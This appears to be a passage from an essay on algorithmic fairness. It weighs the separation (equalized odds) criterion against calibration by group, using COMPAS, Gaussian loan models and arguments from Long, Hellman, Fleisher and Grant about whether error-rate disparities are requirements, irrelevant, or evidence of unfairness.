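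The argument about Filbert depends on why the error rates differ between the sections, which the table doesn't show. If the papers that deserve an A were alike in both sections, and the teacher read them alike, the rates would be equal. So either those papers are closer to the borderline in section 2, or the teacher marks papers down for coming from a weaker section. If the papers differ, Filbert would have received a B in either section, and Long is right. If the teacher uses the section as evidence, Filbert might have received an A in section 1, and has the complaint that Long denies. Long stipulates that the teacher uses the same procedure in both sections, but an auditor can't assume this. The grades aren't fully calibrated either, since an A is correct for 18 of 20 papers in section 1 and 6 of 10 in section 2.

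Long also argues that equal false positive rates can be a bad goal. Suppose a city gives cash to defendants at high risk of rearrest instead of detaining them. In the Florida data on COMPAS, Black defendants have the higher rearrest rate, so equalizing false positive rates would require a stricter cut-off for them. The city would turn away some Black defendants while paying white defendants with the same risk. Fleisher describes a similar case from Clinton Castro, in which defendants at high risk of violence receive vouchers for free counselling. More harmless men than harmless women receive a voucher they don't need, which hardly seems unfair.

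A defender of separation can answer that an error rate matters only if the error hurts someone, and that false positives in these cases benefit the people misclassified. This is reasonable, but it means that we must know what a prediction is for before judging its error rates, and the formula R ⊥ A | Y does not include that information.

### What the criterion leaves out

Separation depends only on predictions, groups and outcomes, so it doesn't distinguish between procedures that produce the same table of these for different reasons. Suppose one bank refuses ten applicants in group 2 who would have repaid because their payslips are missing, and another refuses ten such applicants because of their surnames. If the banks' other decisions match, their error rates are the same.

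Violations of separation are just as ambiguous. In the Gaussian loan model, consider a bank that predicts profit from the credit rating alone. Among people with the same outcome, its predictions average 1 higher for the higher group. A second institution could take a reading of the outcome that is equally noisy in both groups, then add 1 to the reading of everyone in the higher group. If each reading is half the outcome plus noise of variance ½, the predictions, groups and outcomes have the same joint distribution as at the bank. Many people would object to the second institution, because it adds 1 for group membership, but not to the bank. Baer and colleagues note that Hardt and colleagues raised this problem when they introduced equalized odds.

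Obliviousness also makes outside audits possible. ProPublica could compare defendants' COMPAS scores with their later arrests without having the formula or its exact inputs. Separation is therefore still worth checking, even though obliviousness is a reason not to rely on it alone.

A further objection is that nobody knows the outcome when the decision is made. Long thinks separation seems attractive because people confuse such decisions with ones where the facts are known. Suppose the caving trip has 120 places, and the organiser knows of 50 men and 100 women who are short enough. The fair course is a lottery that gives each of them the same 20 per cent chance of exclusion. False positive rates resemble the chances in this lottery, but an organiser who has to guess heights from strides can't hold the lottery, because nobody knows who is short enough to enter.

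Grant accepts that decision makers can't always tell whether they are meeting the criterion. People's duty to gather evidence before they decide gives some support to a standard of this kind, because that duty is hard to explain if fairness depends only on the evidence they already have.

Separation also treats the recorded outcome as the true one. Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, recalls a 1976 Supreme Court case in which Oklahoma used arrests for drunk driving to defend a higher drinking age for men. Justice Brennan objected that police arrested reckless young men, while their female counterparts were "chivalrously escorted home". Suppose 50 of 100 people in each of two groups reoffend, and police arrest 40 of them in group 1 and 20 in group 2. A perfect prediction of arrest satisfies separation with arrest as the response, but it labels 80 per cent of the reoffenders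 in group 1 as high risk and only 40 per cent of those in group 2.

Correct records can reflect injustice too. Hellman imagines a parole board that counts childhood abuse against prisoners because people abused as children reoffend more often. The board has its facts right, but it adds to a wrong these prisoners have already suffered, which Hellman calls compounding injustice. Ben Eidelson observes that concerns of this sort grow as predictions become more accurate (*Abstracts Copenhagen Workshop on Algorithmic Fairness*, Aarhus University, 2020).

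Traag and Waltman (2022) argue in *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* that if gender has an unjustified effect on researchers' productivity, and universities appoint people by productivity, the appointments are unfair with respect to gender even though the universities add no bias of their own. A perfect prediction of productivity would satisfy separation but preserve the whole effect of gender. Castro, O'Brien and Schwan, in *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, discuss a principle of equal opportunity that requires both that applications be judged fairly and that everyone have a sufficient chance to develop the qualifications. Separation uses only predictions, groups and outcomes, which don't show whether people had that chance.

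Calibration by group relies on the same records as separation, so bad records give no reason to prefer it. When the records are bad, a score can satisfy either criterion and still be unfair. Long also distinguishes rearrest from reoffending in the case of COMPAS. If judges read a score for rearrest as a score for reoffending, they should correct for the difference, and equalizing false positive rates would do that only by accident.

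### When the outcome is a quantity

It is more natural to say that everyone who repaid a loan deserved one than to say that everyone whose loan earned the bank exactly 2,000 dollars deserved the same forecast. One of those borrowers may have had a sound business, and another a weak business and a lucky season. Separation puts them in the same class because their loans earned the same amount, although their prospects differed. In the loan model, the prospects of borrowers with the same outcome differed between the groups, so the accurate forecasts did too.

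Enforcing separation then creates a complaint that passes Long's own test. In the loan model, two applicants with the same credit rating and the same expected profit received predictions of 1.6 and 0.4 because they belonged to different groups. The applicant who received 0.4 has a reason to prefer being in the other group. Ratings do sometimes understate the lower group's prospects, which could justify an adjustment. But the size of the adjustment depends on how much luck affects the outcome, not on how biased the ratings are, so it would match the bias only by coincidence.

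The objection is weaker when the response depends less on luck. Suppose an employer predicts workers' output, with the same variances and the same difference between groups as in the loan model. If the response is output in a single year, the best prediction differs between the groups by 1 among workers with the same output. If the response is average output over nine years, and each year's luck is independent, the difference shrinks to 0.2. People with the same nine-year record have much more similar abilities than people with the same one-year record, so there is a better case for treating them alike. The choice of response therefore matters morally even when every possible response is measured correctly.

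### What each relaxation protects

Conditional-mean separation prevents predictions from being higher on average for one group than for another among people with the same outcome. This is arguably the most important part of the criterion. Hellman gives the example of an exam that measures men's knowledge less accurately than women's, and argues that one can't tell whether it is unfair to men without knowing whether it gives them better grades than they deserve, worse grades, or some of each.

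They still permit more erratic predictions for one group. If an exam's grades are more erratic for men, a well-prepared man may fail to stand out from less prepared men, which is a loss to him. Hellman replies that if the reader of the grades doesn't know anyone's sex, a well-prepared woman with the same grade also fails to stand out from those men. Both could ask for a better exam, but the man has no complaint on grounds of sex. This reply fails when the decision maker knows each person's group. A bank that knows its forecasts for group 2 are erratic may give all of them less weight, and group 2's good borrowers then lose more than group 1's.

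Mean-and-variance separation rules out that difference in spread, but the noise it can require harms some borrowers in the better-predicted group and helps nobody in the other, so the levelling-down objection is strongest here. *Does the End Justify the Means?* (2022) treats random and group-specific cut-offs as separate moral questions, and they raise different worries. A random cut-off treats identical people differently for no reason, while a group-specific one treats otherwise identical people differently because of their group. Matching the variances also doesn't protect individuals from rare, very large errors, which may be concentrated in one group.

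Equalized correlations protects least, because approving too many of group 2's defaulters can offset refusing too many of its repayers. Hellman argues against this kind of offsetting. If an exam wrongly fails well-prepared men, unprepared men who never took it may face less competition for jobs, but their gain doesn't make the exam fair to the men it failed. Likewise, a loan to a defaulter doesn't compensate a repayer whom the bank turned away, even if both belong to group 2.

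### Requirement, irrelevance or evidence

The case for requiring separation is most convincing for people whom the evidence misrepresents. Grant points out that social marginalisation tends to produce evidence that people lack the qualities institutions look for. For example, some accepted risk factors for reoffending are in effect measures of economic opportunity. A poor defendant who is unlikely to reoffend will then look riskier than a richer defendant who is equally unlikely to. A court that uses its evidence as well as possible will detain the poor defendant more readily, and on this view it wrongs that person even though its reasoning is sound.

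Someone who holds this position doesn't have to recommend levelling down. They can say that a court should meet the requirement through better evidence, and that a violation is still wrong even when it is unavoidable. But they must accept that institutions often cannot act completely fairly, and that the requirement usually conflicts with calibration by group. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, reduce the conflict with a weaker form of calibration called Spanning, which is compatible with equalized odds even in nontrivial cases.

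The opposite position is that error rates are *irrelevant* once the decision maker has chosen the right cut-off. Long derives the cut-off from the costs of the two errors. If needless detention costs c₁ and mistaken release costs c₂, both compared with the correct decision, a judge who wants the lowest expected cost should detain a defendant whose probability of rearrest is above

c₁ / (c₁ + c₂).

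With costs of 4 and 1, the cut-off is 80 per cent. If detention does more damage in Black communities, so that c₁ is 9 for Black defendants, their cut-off should be 90 per cent. The different cut-offs are fair because the harms differ, and the calculation does not use the groups' false positive rates. Long does allow that those rates can matter indirectly in three ways. Each needless detention may do more harm in a community that already suffers many, and other people may draw harmful generalisations about a group from its high rate. Either effect would raise c₁. Unequal rates can also be a sign of miscalibration or underlying inequality, which is a reason to examine the procedure.

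Corbett-Davies and Goel similarly urge designers to directly confront the trade-offs in a decision, and warn that formal criteria can harm the groups they are meant to protect. *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (Kasy, 2024) is more critical of the whole approach. It argues that most definitions of bias encode the decision maker's interests, and that researchers should instead measure how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare across and within groups.

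A bank can discriminate blatantly while using a calibrated score and a sensible cut-off, as Fleisher illustrates with a case from Benjamin Eva. A bank that wants to avoid Black applicants scores people by postcode alone. To put numbers on it, suppose 90 per cent of applicants in a rich postcode repay and 60 per cent in a poor one, whatever their race, so the score is calibrated by group. The rich postcode is home to 80 of 100 white applicants and 20 of 100 Black applicants. If the bank lends only there, it approves 72 of 84 white repayers (86 per cent) and 18 of 66 Black repayers (27 per cent). Those rates would lead an auditor to ask why the bank ignores everything else it could know about applicants. Long can also condemn this bank, since Long treats calibration only as a necessary condition, but a calibration check wouldn't have exposed the discrimination.

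An attractive view treats violations of separation as *defeasible evidence*, which can support a charge of unfairness without proving it. Hellman defends a version of this view for a related measure, the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. Hellman argues that calibration is relevant to what we should believe, whereas fairness mostly concerns what we do, which depends on how bad each kind of error is. A doctor may rightly treat a baby for rabies even if infection is very unlikely, because a missed case is fatal. If courts required proof beyond reasonable doubt for white defendants but only a balance of probabilities for Black ones, they would be weighing the same errors differently by race, and a difference in the ratio between the two groups can be a sign of this.

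Long's example of the miscalibrated score shows that belief and action are harder to separate than Hellman suggests, since a judge with wrong beliefs about risk detains the wrong people. Hellman also concedes that infra-marginality affects the ratio. If police arrested the first hundred people they met, a court applying its usual standards should free far more of them than of a hundred people arrested on well-founded suspicion. Unequal ratios are therefore a reason to check the data for bias and to hesitate before using it, especially when a group has suffered discrimination, but they are not unfair in themselves. Separation guarantees equal ratios, but ratios can be equal without it. For example, error rates of 10 and 20 per cent in one group and 20 and 40 per cent in the other have the same ratio, although both rates are twice as high in the second group.

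Fleisher extends the evidential view to all the statistical criteria, including calibration. If a city treats every house for lead paint by giving each the maximum risk score, and Black homeowners' houses contain lead more often, the score violates calibration by group, yet nobody has grounds for complaint. The score satisfies separation because it is constant. Whether a violation counts as evidence of unfairness depends on the task and on what people already know about it. In *Framing Computational Fairness and Non-Discrimination*, Hinsch (2026) opposes the idea that several criteria each contribute something, arguing that procedural fairness rests on a single formal criterion and that questions of distributive justice are separate.

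How much evidence a violation provides depends on how often fair predictors also violate separation. If every unfair predictor violates it, but so do nine in ten fair ones, finding a violation raises the probability of unfairness from 50 per cent to only about 53 per cent. When features precede a noisy outcome and the groups differ on average, almost every accurate predictor violates separation, so a violation alone is very weak evidence of unfairness. The size of the violation is more informative. In the Gaussian loan model, an accurate forecast that ignores group membership produces a difference of 1 at each outcome. A difference of 2 would need explaining, and a bank with no difference has probably adjusted its forecasts by group.
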